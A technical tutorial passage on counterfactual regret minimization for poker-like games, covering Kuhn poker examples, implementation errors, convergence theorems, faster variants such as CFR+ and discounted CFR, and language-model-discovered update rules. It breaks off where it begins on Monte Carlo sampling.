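Always calling with the queen is a good response to an opponent who bets at random. Half of that opponent's bets come from the jack, well above the one quarter needed to make calling worthwhile. But if player 1 always calls, player 2 has no reason to bluff, because betting the jack loses 2 chips and checking it loses only 1. If player 2 then bets only with the king, player 1 should fold every queen, but always folding lets player 2 bluff without being called.

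In equilibrium, player 1 calls just often enough that player 2 gains nothing by bluffing more or less. If player 1 opens by checking every queen and king, player 2 loses 2 by betting the jack against the king. Against the queen, the bet wins 1 if player 1 folds and loses 2 if player 1 calls. Betting the jack therefore does as well as checking it when player 1 calls with the queen one third of the time. If player 1 instead bets every king and checks every queen, this calling frequency rises to two thirds. Kuhn's solution gives player 1 a family of equilibrium strategies, with calling frequencies from one third to two thirds.

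CFR takes several iterations to start moving in this direction. In iteration 2, player 1 bets every queen and so never reaches the decision in the queen example, but the regrets there still change. Player 2 now bets every card after a check, which raises the weights to 1/6 each. Folding is worth −1/3 and calling 0, so the total regret for folding falls to −5/12 while the total for calling stays at 1/12. Gibson works through the same two iterations in a version of the game where player 1 always receives the queen, which makes all these values three times as large.

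Player 1 never checks in iteration 2, so player 2's information sets after a check have weight zero and their regret totals don't change. In iteration 3, player 1 checks a quarter of the time with a queen or king, and then calls every bet. Bluffing with the jack therefore does badly, and player 2's regret totals for betting and checking the jack become equal, at 1/24 each. In iteration 4, player 2 bluffs with the jack only half the time.

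Even then, a third of the bets come from the jack and calling is still right. Folding the queen becomes better only when player 2 bets the jack less than a third of the time. By then the total regret for folding has fallen to −3/4 or lower, and player 1 won't fold any queens until it has climbed back above zero. The strategy in any single iteration tends to lag behind the opponent and then overshoot, which is why CFR returns the average strategy.

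### Common implementation errors

A program with a mistake in it usually still runs and still produces probabilities that look reasonable. It helps to compare its numbers with a case worked out by hand. The table shows what different programs would give for the queen example after two iterations:

| Program | Total for calling | Total for folding | Reported probability of calling |
|---|---|---|---|
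| Correct | 1/12 | −5/12 | 1/2 |
| Weights regret by the player's own reach too | 1/24 | −1/24 | 1/2 |
| Averages strategies without reach weights | 1/12 | −5/12 | 3/4 |
| Gives player 2 the payoffs of player 1 | 1/12 | −1/12 | 1/2 |
| Reports the last strategy | 1/12 | −5/12 | 1 |

If a program multiplies regrets by the player's own reach probability, the cumulative regrets stop changing at information sets the player no longer reaches, even if the opponent's strategy would still allow the player to get there. Exploitability can then level off well above zero. A related mistake is to swap the weights used for regrets and for the average strategy. Neller and Lanctot's code for Kuhn poker correctly weights regrets by the opponent's reach and the strategies in the average by the player's own reach.

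The weights in the average are easy to overlook because they don't affect the regrets. The average strategy should produce the same results as a player who picks one of the past iterations at random before the deal and follows its strategy for the whole hand. After two iterations, such a player checks the queen only if iteration 1 comes up, and then only half the time. If player 2 bets, the player calls half the time, so the probability of planning to check and call is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. The weighted average also gives 1/8, from a 1/4 chance of checking and a 1/2 chance of calling. An unweighted average has a 3/4 chance of calling, which gives 3/16. In a program that omits the weights, the regrets typically fall as they should while the exploitability of the average strategy stays too high.

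Sign errors are usually the easiest to spot, because one player learns to minimise its own payoff. In the example, player 2 learns to fold the king and call with the jack. Neller and Lanctot's code reverses the sign of the payoff at every step up the tree, so it doesn't need to track whose payoff it is handling. This works in Kuhn poker, where the players alternate. But in a game with several betting rounds, the player who calls at the end of one round may act first in the next, and the sign must not change between those two decisions.

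Neller and Lanctot call the use of the average strategy the point about CFR that is "most often misunderstood". Strategies from single iterations are erratic, and an action that belongs in the equilibrium may have a negative total regret, and so a probability of zero, when the program stops. The exploitability of the last strategy therefore tends to fluctuate instead of settling. Gibson deliberately used the last strategy for three-player hold'em, where CFR is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium anyway. Leaving out the strategy sums saved memory, and the resulting program won its event at the 2013 Annual Computer Poker Competition.

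A programmer who adapts Neller and Lanctot's code to visit the full tree may forget to multiply by the probability of each deal. The original program doesn't need this factor because it deals one random hand per iteration, but a program that goes through all the deals does. Testing on Kuhn poker won't reveal the mistake. All six deals are equally likely, so leaving out the factor makes every regret six times too large, and regret matching still produces the same strategies. The error affects the strategies only in games where some chance events are more likely than others.

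Their code also recalculates the strategy every time it visits an information set. It visits each set at most once when an iteration uses one deal, but if an iteration used all the deals, it would visit the queen's information set twice. The update from the jack history would then change the strategy before the code reached the king history. Strass prevents this by storing the strategies for the current and next iterations separately.

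The exploitability of the average strategy provides an overall check on a CFR program, and should shrink towards zero if the program is correct. OpenSpiel's example program runs CFR on Kuhn poker for 100 iterations by default and prints this figure every ten iterations. Player 1's expected payoff under the average strategies should also approach −1/18, the known value of Kuhn poker, though a program can get close to that value with strategies that are still easy to exploit.

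## Why the average strategy approaches equilibrium

The proof for regret matching covers only one decision at a time. CFR's guarantee for the whole game depends on two further theorems, one relating counterfactual regrets to external regret and the other relating external regret to equilibrium.

### From local regrets to the whole game

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's average external regret is at most the sum of the positive counterfactual regrets at that player's information sets, divided by the number of iterations:

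$$R_i^T\le\frac{1}{T}\sum_{I}\max_a\max\big(R_i^T(I,a),0\big)$$

The proof works backwards from the end of the game. Let $F(I)$ be the most that the player could have gained from $I$ onwards by following one fixed plan in every iteration, using the same weights for chance and the opponent as counterfactual regret does. At a player's last decision, a plan is just an action, so $F(I)$ is the largest regret total there. Earlier in the game, the plan starts with some action $a$. Its gain is the regret for $a$ with later play unchanged, plus whatever better play gains at the information sets that can come next:

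$$F(I)=\max_a\Big(R_i^T(I,a)+\sum_{I'\text{ after }a}F(I')\Big)$$

We replace every negative term with zero and add the terms for the information sets that follow any action at $I$, not only the best one. Neither change can make the right-hand side smaller, so $F(I)$ is at most the positive regret at $I$ plus the positive part of $F$ at each of the next information sets. Applying this bound from the last decisions back to the first leaves only the sum in the theorem.

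The argument relies on perfect recall. Players who remember everything can reach each of their information sets by only one sequence of their own decisions, so the later information sets form separate branches. The best plan for one branch can't conflict with the best plan for another, and the sum includes no information set twice.

The bound can be loose because it includes regret at decisions that the best plan avoids. In the first iteration of Kuhn poker, the largest regrets at player 1's six information sets add up to 19/24. Player 1's external regret is only 3/8, which is the gain from always betting, and a player who always bets never has to call or fold.

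### From low regret to equilibrium

The second theorem is that if both players in a two-player zero-sum game have average regret of at most ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium. It applies to any method that keeps regret low, not only CFR. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013) gives a short proof.

Since playing the average strategy amounts to playing a randomly chosen past iteration, any fixed strategy of player 1 earns the same against player 2's average, $\bar\sigma_2$, as it would have earned on average over the past iterations. The best fixed strategy in hindsight is then a best response to $\bar\sigma_2$, and player 1's regret is

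$$R_1^T=b_1(\bar\sigma_2)-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T u_1(\sigma^t)$$

The same formula holds for player 2 with the roles reversed. When we add the two, the payoffs from actual play cancel, because whatever one player won the other lost:

$$R_1^T+R_2^T=b_1(\bar\sigma_2)+b_2(\bar\sigma_1)$$

The right-hand side is the exploitability of the average strategies, so their exploitability is at most 2ε. Neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching strategies, because the other player's best response earns that other player at least as much as their current strategy does.

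We can check the equation after one iteration of Kuhn poker, when the average strategies are still uniform. The regrets are 3/8 for player 1 and 13/24 for player 2, which add up to 11/12. Best responses to uniform play earn 1/2 for player 1 and 5/12 for player 2, which also add up to 11/12.

Both players need low regret for their average strategies to approach equilibrium. Against an opponent who always plays rock, a regret-matching player soon plays paper almost every time and has little regret. But its average strategy is then nearly pure paper, which loses heavily to scissors. The theorem doesn't apply because the opponent's regret is large.

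### How many iterations the proof requires

Adding up the regret matching bound, $\Delta\sqrt{m/T}$ for payoff range $\Delta$ and $m$ actions, over a player's $|\mathcal I_i|$ information sets gives the 2007 bound:

$$R_i^T\le\frac{\Delta\,|\mathcal I_i|\sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Payoffs in Kuhn poker run from −2 to 2, a range of 4. With six information sets and two actions at each, the bound is $4\times6\times\sqrt2/\sqrt T$, or about $33.9/\sqrt T$. Guaranteeing that each player's average regret is below 0.01 takes about 11.5 million iterations. Exploitability is the sum of the two regrets, so guaranteeing that it is below 0.01 takes about 46 million.

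CFR is much faster than this in practice. In an experiment in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), exploitability first fell below 0.01 after 930 iterations, while the guarantee requires about 50,000 times as many. The experiment measured exploitability exactly, by trying all 64 complete plans for each player.

In 2009, Lanctot and colleagues tightened the bound by replacing the number of information sets with $M_i$, a constant that depends on the structure of the game. If the player's information sets are grouped by the sequence of actions the player took to reach them, $M_i$ is the sum of the square roots of the group sizes. It is at least the square root of the number of information sets and at most the number itself.

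The square root arises because only one information set in a group can come up in any one hand. The group's weights for chance and the opponent therefore add up to at most 1 in each iteration, whereas the 2007 bound allows a weight of 1 at every information set.

Player 1 in Kuhn poker has three information sets before taking any action and three after checking, so $M_1=\sqrt3+\sqrt3$, or about 3.5. Player 2 acts only once per hand, so all six information sets belong to one group and $M_2=\sqrt6$, or about 2.4. Guaranteeing exploitability of 0.01 then takes about 11 million iterations instead of 46 million. The improvement grows with the size of the deck. For a 500-card version, in which each player has 1,000 information sets, Lanctot and colleagues give $M_1$ as 45 and $M_2$ as 32.

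Later bounds are tighter still, but far from what happens in practice. In *Time and Space*, Burch (2017) reduced the effect of chance events and got a bound for limit hold'em at least 26,000 times smaller than the best earlier one. CFR+ had essentially solved the game after 1,579 iterations, but the new bound on the first player's regret takes 7,767 iterations to fall below the payoff range, which regret can't exceed anyway.

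These bounds show that CFR will converge and roughly how the computation required grows with the size of the game, but they don't help much in deciding when to stop. Measuring exploitability directly every so often works better, and each measurement takes about as much computation as one iteration.

### Why the last strategy can cycle

The theorem applies to the average strategy, and the strategies in individual rounds can still be easy to exploit. Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors play rock, then paper, then scissors, and keep repeating this cycle. Every round is a tie, and any fixed action would also have broken even over each cycle. Neither player therefore has any regret after a full cycle, and both average strategies are the equilibrium strategy. But an opponent who knew a player's strategy for any one round would be certain to win that round.

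Regret matching cycles for a related reason, though it doesn't produce this exact sequence. In an equilibrium with mixing, each player is indifferent between the actions they mix, so they have no payoff incentive to keep the equilibrium probabilities. The probabilities keep overshooting their equilibrium values, as those for bluffing and calling do in Kuhn poker, but the swings tend to cancel in the average.

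Burch plotted the regrets in a version of matching pennies, a game in which each player secretly picks heads or tails. The regrets for the two actions rose and fell in opposition while both grew roughly like $\sqrt T$. In Kuhn poker, the exploitability of CFR's average strategy fell roughly like $T^{-0.8}$, while that of the current strategy fell only like $T^{-0.25}$. At those rates, halving exploitability takes about 2.4 times as many iterations with the average and 16 times as many with the current strategy. (These runs updated the players in turn, which is faster than the simultaneous updates in the proof.)

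In some games the last strategy doesn't converge. *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret-Matching Algorithms in Games* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2023) tested regret matching plus and several variants on a game with three actions per player and a single equilibrium. For three of the four methods, the exploitability of the current strategies was still around 0.1 after 100,000 iterations. The paper also proved that the last strategy of regret matching plus does converge if the game has a strict equilibrium, in which each strategy is the only best response to the other. This is little help in poker, because a strict equilibrium can't involve mixing.

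A last strategy that converges would save the memory used for the strategy sums and avoid averaging, which is awkward when a neural network represents the strategy. Some newer methods achieve this. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) proves that the last strategy of one such method converges in every zero-sum game with a payoff table.

### The 2007 poker experiment

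Zinkevich and colleagues simplified limit hold'em with card abstraction, which groups similar hands into buckets and makes the program treat all hands in a bucket alike. They left the betting rules unchanged.

They sorted hands by the expected square of their final probability of winning. Squaring favours hands whose prospects will become clearer. A hand that is sure to end up with a 50% chance of winning scores 0.25, while one equally likely to become a certain win or a certain loss scores 0.5. They divided the hands into ten buckets of equal size in the first betting round. In each later round, they divided the hands that shared a bucket history into ten new buckets. The players remembered their earlier buckets, so the simplified game still had perfect recall.

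Each iteration drew one sequence of buckets for each player and updated only the 6,378 information sets in the simplified game that this deal could reach. The two-week run completed 2 billion iterations, at about 1,700 a second. The final exploitability was 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. It had dropped below 13 thousandths after 200 million iterations, when the program had visited each game state fewer than 2.5 times on average.

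The paper also solved three coarser versions and played the strategies against each other in real hold'em. The last two columns are in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

| Buckets per round | Game states (billions) | Iterations (millions) | Exploitability within its own game | Result against the ten-bucket strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.45 | 100 | 3.4 | −20 |
| 6 | 27.7 | 200 | 3.1 | −14 |
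| 8 | 276 | 750 | 2.7 | −6 |
| 10 | 1,646 | 2,000 | 2.2 | |

These exploitability figures don't carry over to real poker. The five-bucket strategy had an exploitability of only 3.4 in its own game, but it lost 20 per hand to an opponent that could tell more hands apart. The ten-bucket strategy's figure of 2.2 also assumes an opponent who sees only the simplified version of the cards. A real opponent can use every strategy available in the simplified game and many more, so the ten-bucket strategy's exploitability in real hold'em is at least 2.2.

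The same thing happens if we simplify Kuhn poker by putting the queen and king in one bucket. Suppose player 1 always checks and then calls with either card. When one player has the queen and the other the king, player 2 breaks even on average in the simplified game, whether they bet or check. But a player 2 who can tell the cards apart will bet the king and check the queen. This wins 2 chips half the time and loses 1 the other half, an average profit of half a chip on those deals. No best response within the simplified game can earn this profit.

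More buckets usually help, as they did in 2007, but Burch notes that a finer abstraction can produce a more exploitable strategy, even when it only splits existing buckets.

### More than two players and other payoffs

When payoffs don't sum to zero, the payoffs from actual play no longer cancel in the second theorem. Players can then do well by coordinating from round to round, and averaging each player's strategy separately destroys that coordination.

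Gibson gives an example in which neither player has any regret, but one player's average strategy does worse than a single alternative whatever the opponent does. In a similar game, two players each earn 4 if they both pick A or both pick B, and nothing if one picks A and the other picks B. Player 1 can also pick C, which earns 3 whatever Player 2 does. If the players alternate between both picking A and both picking B, they earn 4 every round and have no regret. But each player's average strategy is to pick A or B with equal probability. If they play these strategies independently, they match half the time and earn 2 on average, so Player 1 would do better with C.

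The average strategies still approximate an equilibrium if the game is nearly zero-sum. Gibson proved that if the two players' payoffs always add up to within δ of zero, average regret of at most ε gives a 2(ε + δ)-equilibrium. In tests on a shortened hold'em with bonuses and penalties of up to 35%, the strategies were much closer to equilibrium than this bound guarantees. They clearly failed to converge to an exact equilibrium in only one of the modified games.

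With three players, the proof fails even if the payoffs sum to zero. Each player faces two opponents whose strategies changed together over the iterations, and averaging each opponent's strategy separately loses that correlation. Low regret still leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium, but that equilibrium describes joint play and doesn't give each player a good strategy to use alone.

Results in practice have been mixed. Earlier researchers ran CFR for 100 million iterations on three-player Leduc poker, a small game with two betting rounds, and a player could still gain 0.130 by switching strategies. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reports 30 runs on three-player Leduc in which the largest possible gain was 0.017 after 10,000 iterations. CFR can get close to equilibrium in a three-player game, but there is no general theorem for when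 it will.

Gibson offers a partial explanation of why CFR still plays well in such games. Under certain conditions, CFR eventually stops using actions that are worse than some alternative no matter what the opponents do. With three players, the theory also gives no clear reason to prefer the average strategy. In three-player hold'em, Gibson's average strategy took 20 days of computation to reach a level of play that the current strategy passed in five days.

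### Players who forget

Without perfect recall, the regret at each information set still shrinks, but the first theorem fails, so external regret may not shrink. In *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues (2012) construct a game in which CFR gets stuck. Player 1 starts at one of two information sets and either passes or continues. If play continues, player 1 later has to choose left or right, but has forgotten which information set they started at.

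Going right is good after one start and bad after the other. These cases balance out, so player 1 has no regret for either direction and keeps choosing at random. Continuing loses money when the later choice is random, so player 1 always passes. Nothing changes from the third iteration onwards. Player 1 could profit by continuing from only one of the starts and then always going right, but this requires changing two decisions together, and CFR evaluates each one separately. If player 1 remembered the start, the later decision would be split into two information sets, and CFR could learn the correct direction for each.

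Programmers sometimes choose imperfect recall anyway, because forgetting old information saves memory. Lanctot and colleagues proved that CFR's guarantee still holds if the forgotten details make no difference to the rest of the game. In their dice version of poker, players roll one die in each of two rounds, and only the sum counts at the end. A player can therefore remember the sum and forget the separate rolls without losing any useful information, which reduces the number of regret totals from 2,610 to 860.

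Researchers also tested cases that the theorem doesn't cover. In the bidding game Bluff, remembering only the last eight bids cut memory use by about 85% and raised average regret very slightly.

Finding an optimal strategy under imperfect recall is NP-hard even for a single player, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses regret matching to look for strategies that a player can't improve by deviating at a single decision point. On 61 test problems, regret matching consistently found such strategies faster than gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude. These strategies can still be far from optimal, since improving them may require changes at several decision points at once.

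## Faster update rules: truncation, discounting, prediction and alternation

Modern CFR programs compute counterfactual regrets as described above, but accumulate them differently, give later iterations more weight, or update the players in turn. Each change takes only a few lines of code. Together they can cut exploitability by orders of magnitude for the same number of iterations, though the proofs explain only part of this speedup.

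### Truncation

Regret matching plus resets every negative total to zero after each iteration. It stores

$$Q^t(a)=\max\big(Q^{t-1}(a)+r^t(a),\,0\big)$$

and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $Q^t$.

Suppose two actions have regret totals of (−5, 2), and the first action now starts to do better by 1 per iteration. The player has been using only the second action, so the new regrets are (1, 0). The old rule's totals become (−4, 2), which still gives the first action zero probability. The truncated rule starts from (0, 2), moves to (1, 2) and plays the first action with probability 1/3. The old rule needs six iterations to reach that probability.

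The truncated totals are never lower than the true regrets, and the potential argument for regret matching still keeps them below $\Delta\sqrt{mT}$, so truncation has the same guarantee for external regret. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold’em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) also proves that, with truncation, regret against a plan that may change its action up to $k-1$ times is at most $k\Delta\sqrt{mT}$. With plain regret matching, regret against a plan that changes only once can grow in proportion to $T$. This partly explains the speedup, since in self-play the best action often changes as the opponent learns.

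### Linear averaging

Early strategies are usually poor, so it makes sense to give them less weight in the average. Linear averaging gives iteration $t$ a weight of $t$:

$$\bar\sigma^T=\frac{2}{T(T+1)}\sum_{t=1}^T t\,\sigma^t$$

At each information set, the program still multiplies by the player's own reach probability. After 100 iterations, the first 50 make up about a quarter of the average instead of half.

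Linear averaging works well with truncation but makes plain CFR worse. Suppose an action's regret is −1 in each of the first 50 iterations and +1 in each of the next 50. The total never rises above zero, so plain regret matching never plays the action, and with equal weights the player ends up with no regret for it. With linear weights, the average regret is about 0.5, because the later iterations count for more. With truncation, the total would have stayed at zero through the first half, and the player would have started playing the action as soon as it improved. Tammelin and colleagues proved that with truncation, linear averaging at most doubles the bound on exploitability.

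Weights of $t^2$ are sometimes even better than linear weights. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* found that they sped up truncated CFR in tests mostly on poker. *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) found that they slowed it down in every game except poker and liar's dice, so linear weights are the safer choice for other games.

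### Updating the players in turn

With alternating updates, player 1 switches to a new strategy first, and player 2 then computes regrets against it instead of the old one.

This breaks the proof that low regret leads to equilibrium, because the players now measure regret from different pairs of strategies and their payoffs no longer cancel. Burch and colleagues repeat a counterexample from earlier work. Player 1 wins 1 if both players pick B, and nobody wins anything otherwise. Both players pick A, then B, then A, and so on. Player 1 picks B whenever player 2 does, so player 1 has no regret. Player 2's updates use player 1's next choice, which is always the opposite one, so player 2 never appears to lose and has no regret either. But each player's average strategy is to pick B half the time, and player 1 could earn 1/2 against that by always picking B, so exploitability stays at 1/2 however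 long they play.

Burch and colleagues repaired the proof by adding a term for improvement, which is how much more player 1's new strategy earns than the old one against the same strategy of player 2:

$$\text{exploitability}=R_1^T+R_2^T-\text{average improvement}$$

In the counterexample the average improvement is −1/2. Under regret matching, with or without truncation, the improvement is provably never negative, so CFR's guarantee still holds with alternating updates, and any positive improvement lowers exploitability further. In the truncation example, player 1 goes from never using the first action to using it a third of the time, which raises the expected payoff by 1/3.

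### The near-solution of limit hold'em

CFR+ combines truncation, linear averaging and alternation, and it updates the whole game tree every iteration. Tammelin and colleagues tested it on ten random games with 1,000 actions per player. It reached an average exploitability of 0.001 in 83 iterations, compared with 510 for plain CFR. It reached 0.0001 in 331 iterations, while plain CFR had not reached that level after 10,000.

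In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta and the programmer Oskari Tammelin used CFR+ to essentially solve two-player limit hold'em. Their program, Cepheus, merged hands only when they differed by irrelevant changes of suit, rather than grouping similar hands into buckets. This left more than 10^13 information sets, a thousand times more than in any imperfect-information game solved before.

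Storing the regrets and the average strategy would have taken 262 tebibytes (TiB). The team reduced this to 10.9 TiB by rounding the values to integers and compressing them. To compress them, they sorted similar hands next to each other, predicted each value from the ones before it, and stored only the prediction errors. They also split the game after the second betting round into 110,565 parts that different machines could process. The computation ran for 68 days on 4,800 processors.

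The resulting strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a forced bet, equal in this game to the small bet used as a unit earlier. The team called the game "essentially solved" because a lifetime of human play would not be enough to distinguish Cepheus from an exact equilibrium with high confidence.

Cepheus used the current CFR+ strategy instead of the average. The theorem doesn't cover this choice, but the current strategy converged faster in practice. The team could measure the strategy's exploitability directly, so they didn't need the theorem to judge its quality.

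### Discounting

Truncation removes old negative regrets but keeps old positive ones, which can be a problem in games where a mistake can lead to a very large loss. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* gives an example with three actions whose payoffs are 0, 1 and −1,000,000. The first iteration plays all three equally often and loses about 333,333 on average, so the first two actions get regrets of about 333,333 and 333,334. The player then splits almost evenly between them, and the first action's regret falls by only about half a point per iteration. CFR+ takes 471,407 iterations to settle on the second action.

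Linear CFR weights both the regrets and the average strategy by $t$, and settles on the second action after 970 iterations. Discounted CFR generalises this. After iteration $t$, it multiplies

- positive totals by $t^\alpha/(t^\alpha+1)$,
- negative totals by $t^\beta/(t^\beta+1)$,
- the sums for the average strategy by $(t/(t+1))^\gamma$.

| Method | α | β | γ | Effect on regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
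| Plain CFR | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | keeps all of them |
| CFR+ with weights of $t^2$ | ∞ | −∞ | 2 | resets negative totals to zero |
| Linear CFR | 1 | 1 | 1 | gives iteration $t$ a weight of $t$ |
| Discounted CFR, recommended | 3/2 | 0 | 2 | halves negative totals and slowly reduces positive ones |

The paper tested these methods on four situations from late in a hand of no-limit hold'em and on a five-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game. The recommended settings matched or beat CFR+ in every test, usually by a factor of two or three in poker. Linear CFR did especially well when the pot was only \$500 but a player could lose up to \$20,000, though CFR+ tended to overtake it in very long runs. Combining linear regret weights with truncation did worse than either alone.

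The recommended settings are a good default for poker. Linear CFR is a better choice if the program samples parts of the tree, because its weights gave an advantage there, while truncation and linear averaging did not. Some programs save time by temporarily skipping actions with very negative totals. These programs need a positive β, such as 1/2, because the recommended β of 0 halves negative totals every iteration, which stops them from becoming very negative.

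### Prediction

A predictive rule estimates the next regrets and adds them to the totals before choosing a strategy:

$$x^{t+1}(a)\propto\max\big(Q^t(a)+\hat r^{\,t+1}(a),\,0\big)$$

Here $\hat r^{\,t+1}(a)$ is the predicted regret. It affects only the next strategy, and the program then adds the actual regret to the stored totals. The simplest prediction is that the next payoffs will equal the last ones, which counts the last regret twice. In the truncation example, the stored totals are (1, 2) and the last regrets were (1, 0), so the rule uses (2, 2) and plays each action half the time.

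Farina and colleagues proved that the total regret is at most $\sqrt2$ times the square root of the sum of squared prediction errors. Regret therefore almost stops growing if the predictions quickly become accurate, and it grows no faster than $\sqrt T$ even if they are poor.

Combining this rule with alternation and weights of $t^2$ gives predictive CFR+, which was tested on 18 games. After 500 iterations on Battleship and a pursuit game, its exploitability was three to six orders of magnitude lower than the other methods'. It was also the fastest method on Kuhn poker, but discounted CFR was faster on Leduc poker and a late-stage hold'em situation. The predictions were much less accurate in the hold'em test, with an average error of about 10^−3, compared with 10^−5 in Goofspiel. It therefore usually makes sense to try predictive CFR+ first outside poker and discounted CFR first in larger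 poker games.

### Is alternation a form of prediction?

Alternation accounts for a large part of the speedup. *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (Li and Huang, 2026) compared update rules on 47 matrix games (games with a payoff table), Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and liar's dice. All the rules used truncation and linear averaging. Updating both players at once left exploitability 41 times higher than updating them in turn in the median matrix game, 119 times higher in Kuhn poker and 321 times higher in Leduc poker.

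The usual explanation is that player 2 responds to player 1's new strategy, which is like having a perfect prediction of it. To test this, Li and Huang built a version that gives player 2 the same information but uses it only as a prediction. The program uses the regret against player 1's new strategy to help determine player 2's next choice, then discards that regret and adds the regret against player 1's old strategy to the stored totals.

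If the explanation were right, this version should have done about as well as alternation, but its exploitability was 33 times higher in the median matrix game, 75 times higher in Kuhn and about 1,500 times higher in Leduc. The results were less clear in liar's dice, where the predictive version was 1.9 times worse in a small game, but 2% better and 9% worse in two larger ones.

In a family of games with two actions per player, the predictive version's stored totals kept falling to or near zero. The temporary prediction then largely determined the strategy, which often jumped from always playing one action to always playing the other. Alternation adds the new regret to the stored totals permanently, so they grow and each further regret changes the strategy less. Making half of the new regret permanent brought the median exploitability within a factor of two of alternation's.

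Fresh information matters too. When Li and Huang made player 2's information just 1% out of date, the median exploitability rose 2.6-fold. They can't fully explain why alternation is so fast, and their theorem about the two-action games relies on an assumption they checked numerically but didn't prove.

Alternation and prediction can be combined, as in predictive CFR+. Using both beat the better of the two alone in 37 of the 47 matrix games, by a median factor of about three. Alternation is easy to add to any two-player program that updates the whole tree, so there is little reason to leave it out.

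### Better convergence rates

The error bounds for CFR, CFR+ and discounted CFR all shrink like $1/\sqrt T$. Other methods have had bounds of order $1/T$ since the early 2000s, but they are slower in practice on large games. Predictive regret matching plus is often the fastest method in experiments, but its convergence can slow to $1/\sqrt T$ even in a game with three actions per player.

Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, trace this to the length of the vector of totals. A longer vector makes the strategy more stable because each new regret has less effect on it. Plain regret matching never shortens the vector of positive totals, but prediction can. Take the stored totals (1, 2) from the example above, with each action played half the time. If the first action is again better by 1, the regrets are (1/2,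 −1/2) and the totals become (1.5, 1.5). The length falls from 2.24 to 2.12, even though the prediction was exactly right. If this keeps happening, the player's strategy becomes erratic and harder for the opponent to predict.

IREG-PRM+ subtracts the same number from every predicted total so that the length stays the same. In the example, (2, 2) becomes about (1.58, 1.58), which has the original length of 2.24. The actual regrets then cannot reduce the length. The method also does an extra evaluation each iteration to improve the prediction.

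In matrix games, the exploitability of the method's average strategy falls like $1/T$, the best possible rate for methods that weight all iterations equally. Like regret matching, the method has no learning rate to tune and doesn't depend on the scale of the payoffs. In experiments, it did about as well as predictive regret matching plus or better. But for CFR on game trees, the guarantee requires an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability. Kuhn poker doesn't have one, because folding the king to a bet is always a mistake.

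### Methods whose last strategy converges

Zhang and colleagues also proved a weaker kind of convergence for individual strategies. At least one of the first $T$ pairs of strategies has exploitability of order $1/\sqrt T$, but it may not be the last pair. A program that measures exploitability as it runs can keep the best pair. In their experiments, the last strategy often converged much faster than the average strategy.

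Neither regret matching plus nor its predictive version has a general guarantee that its last strategy will converge. Li and Huang review several ways to get one, such as changing the game slightly, preventing sudden jumps in the strategy, or using a running average as a reference point. They also cite a proof that the last strategy can converge quickly only if the algorithm forgets old payoffs. Truncation and discounting both forget some of the past, but truncation alone does not guarantee that the last strategy converges.

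According to Zhang and colleagues, an earlier version of regret matching that prevented sudden jumps achieved the $1/T$ rate for the average strategy, but it added a parameter to tune and was slower in practice.

### Rules found by language models

Researchers designed all these rules by hand, but language models can now search for new ones. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) used AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. The model could change how CFR accumulates regrets, turns them into a strategy and averages the strategies. AlphaEvolve started from CFR+ and scored each version by its exploitability after 1,000 iterations on four small games.

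The researchers then compared the best program, VAD-CFR, with seven existing methods on 18 games, including the four from the search. It had the lowest exploitability on 15 of them and ranked in the top three on all 18.

Much of the code turned out to be specific to the four games used in the search. For example, VAD-CFR adjusts its discounting according to how much regrets have fluctuated recently. Removing this feature raised exploitability about sevenfold on those games, but only about 7% on the other 14. Three features mattered much more on the other games:

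- **A late start for the average.** The program ignores the first 500 strategies. Without this delay, exploitability was typically about 100 times higher.
- **Different discounts for positive and negative totals.** Removing this raised exploitability about 12 times.
- **Prediction.** Removing it raised exploitability about eight times.

The researchers built a simpler method, WOP-CFR, from these three features. It discounts positive totals as discounted CFR does, with α = 3/2, but uses β = −0.1 for negative totals. The discount factor for negative totals therefore falls only from 1/2 to 1/3 over 1,000 iterations, while discounted CFR keeps it at 1/2. The researchers nevertheless describe this setting as extreme. To choose a strategy, WOP-CFR discounts the totals once more, adds the last regret multiplied by $1/(1+t/100)$, and raises the positive results to the power 1.5. After iteration 500,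 it averages the strategies with weights of $t^2$.

WOP-CFR had lower exploitability than all the existing methods on 14 of the 18 games. Compared with VAD-CFR, its exploitability was typically about 24% lower on the 14 games that were not part of the search, but about six times higher on the four that were.

These gains may not carry over to other settings. The 500-iteration delay is exactly half the length of the test runs, so a shorter or longer run would probably need a different delay. The results come from a single search, on games with fewer than 350,000 information sets, and the researchers didn't compare their methods with neural-network versions of CFR. Neither new method has been proved to converge.

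## Sampling the game tree and controlling the noise

All the update rules so far need counterfactual values, and computing these exactly takes a pass through the whole tree. In 2009, one pass took 28 seconds for a version of Kuhn poker with 500 cards. Monte Carlo CFR, the sampled form of the algorithm, samples a small part of the tree at random in each iteration and scales up the resulting values. Each update takes much less computation but is noisy, so the program needs more of them.

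### An unbiased estimate from part of the tree

The general scheme groups the game's endings into blocks so that every ending is in at least one block. Each iteration draws one block, with probability $q_j$ for block $Q_j$. An ending $z$ can belong to several blocks, and $q(z)$ is the total probability of the blocks that contain it.

Let $Z_I$ be the endings that play can reach through information set $I$, and let $z[I]$ be the history in $I$ on the way to $z$. Each of these endings contributes

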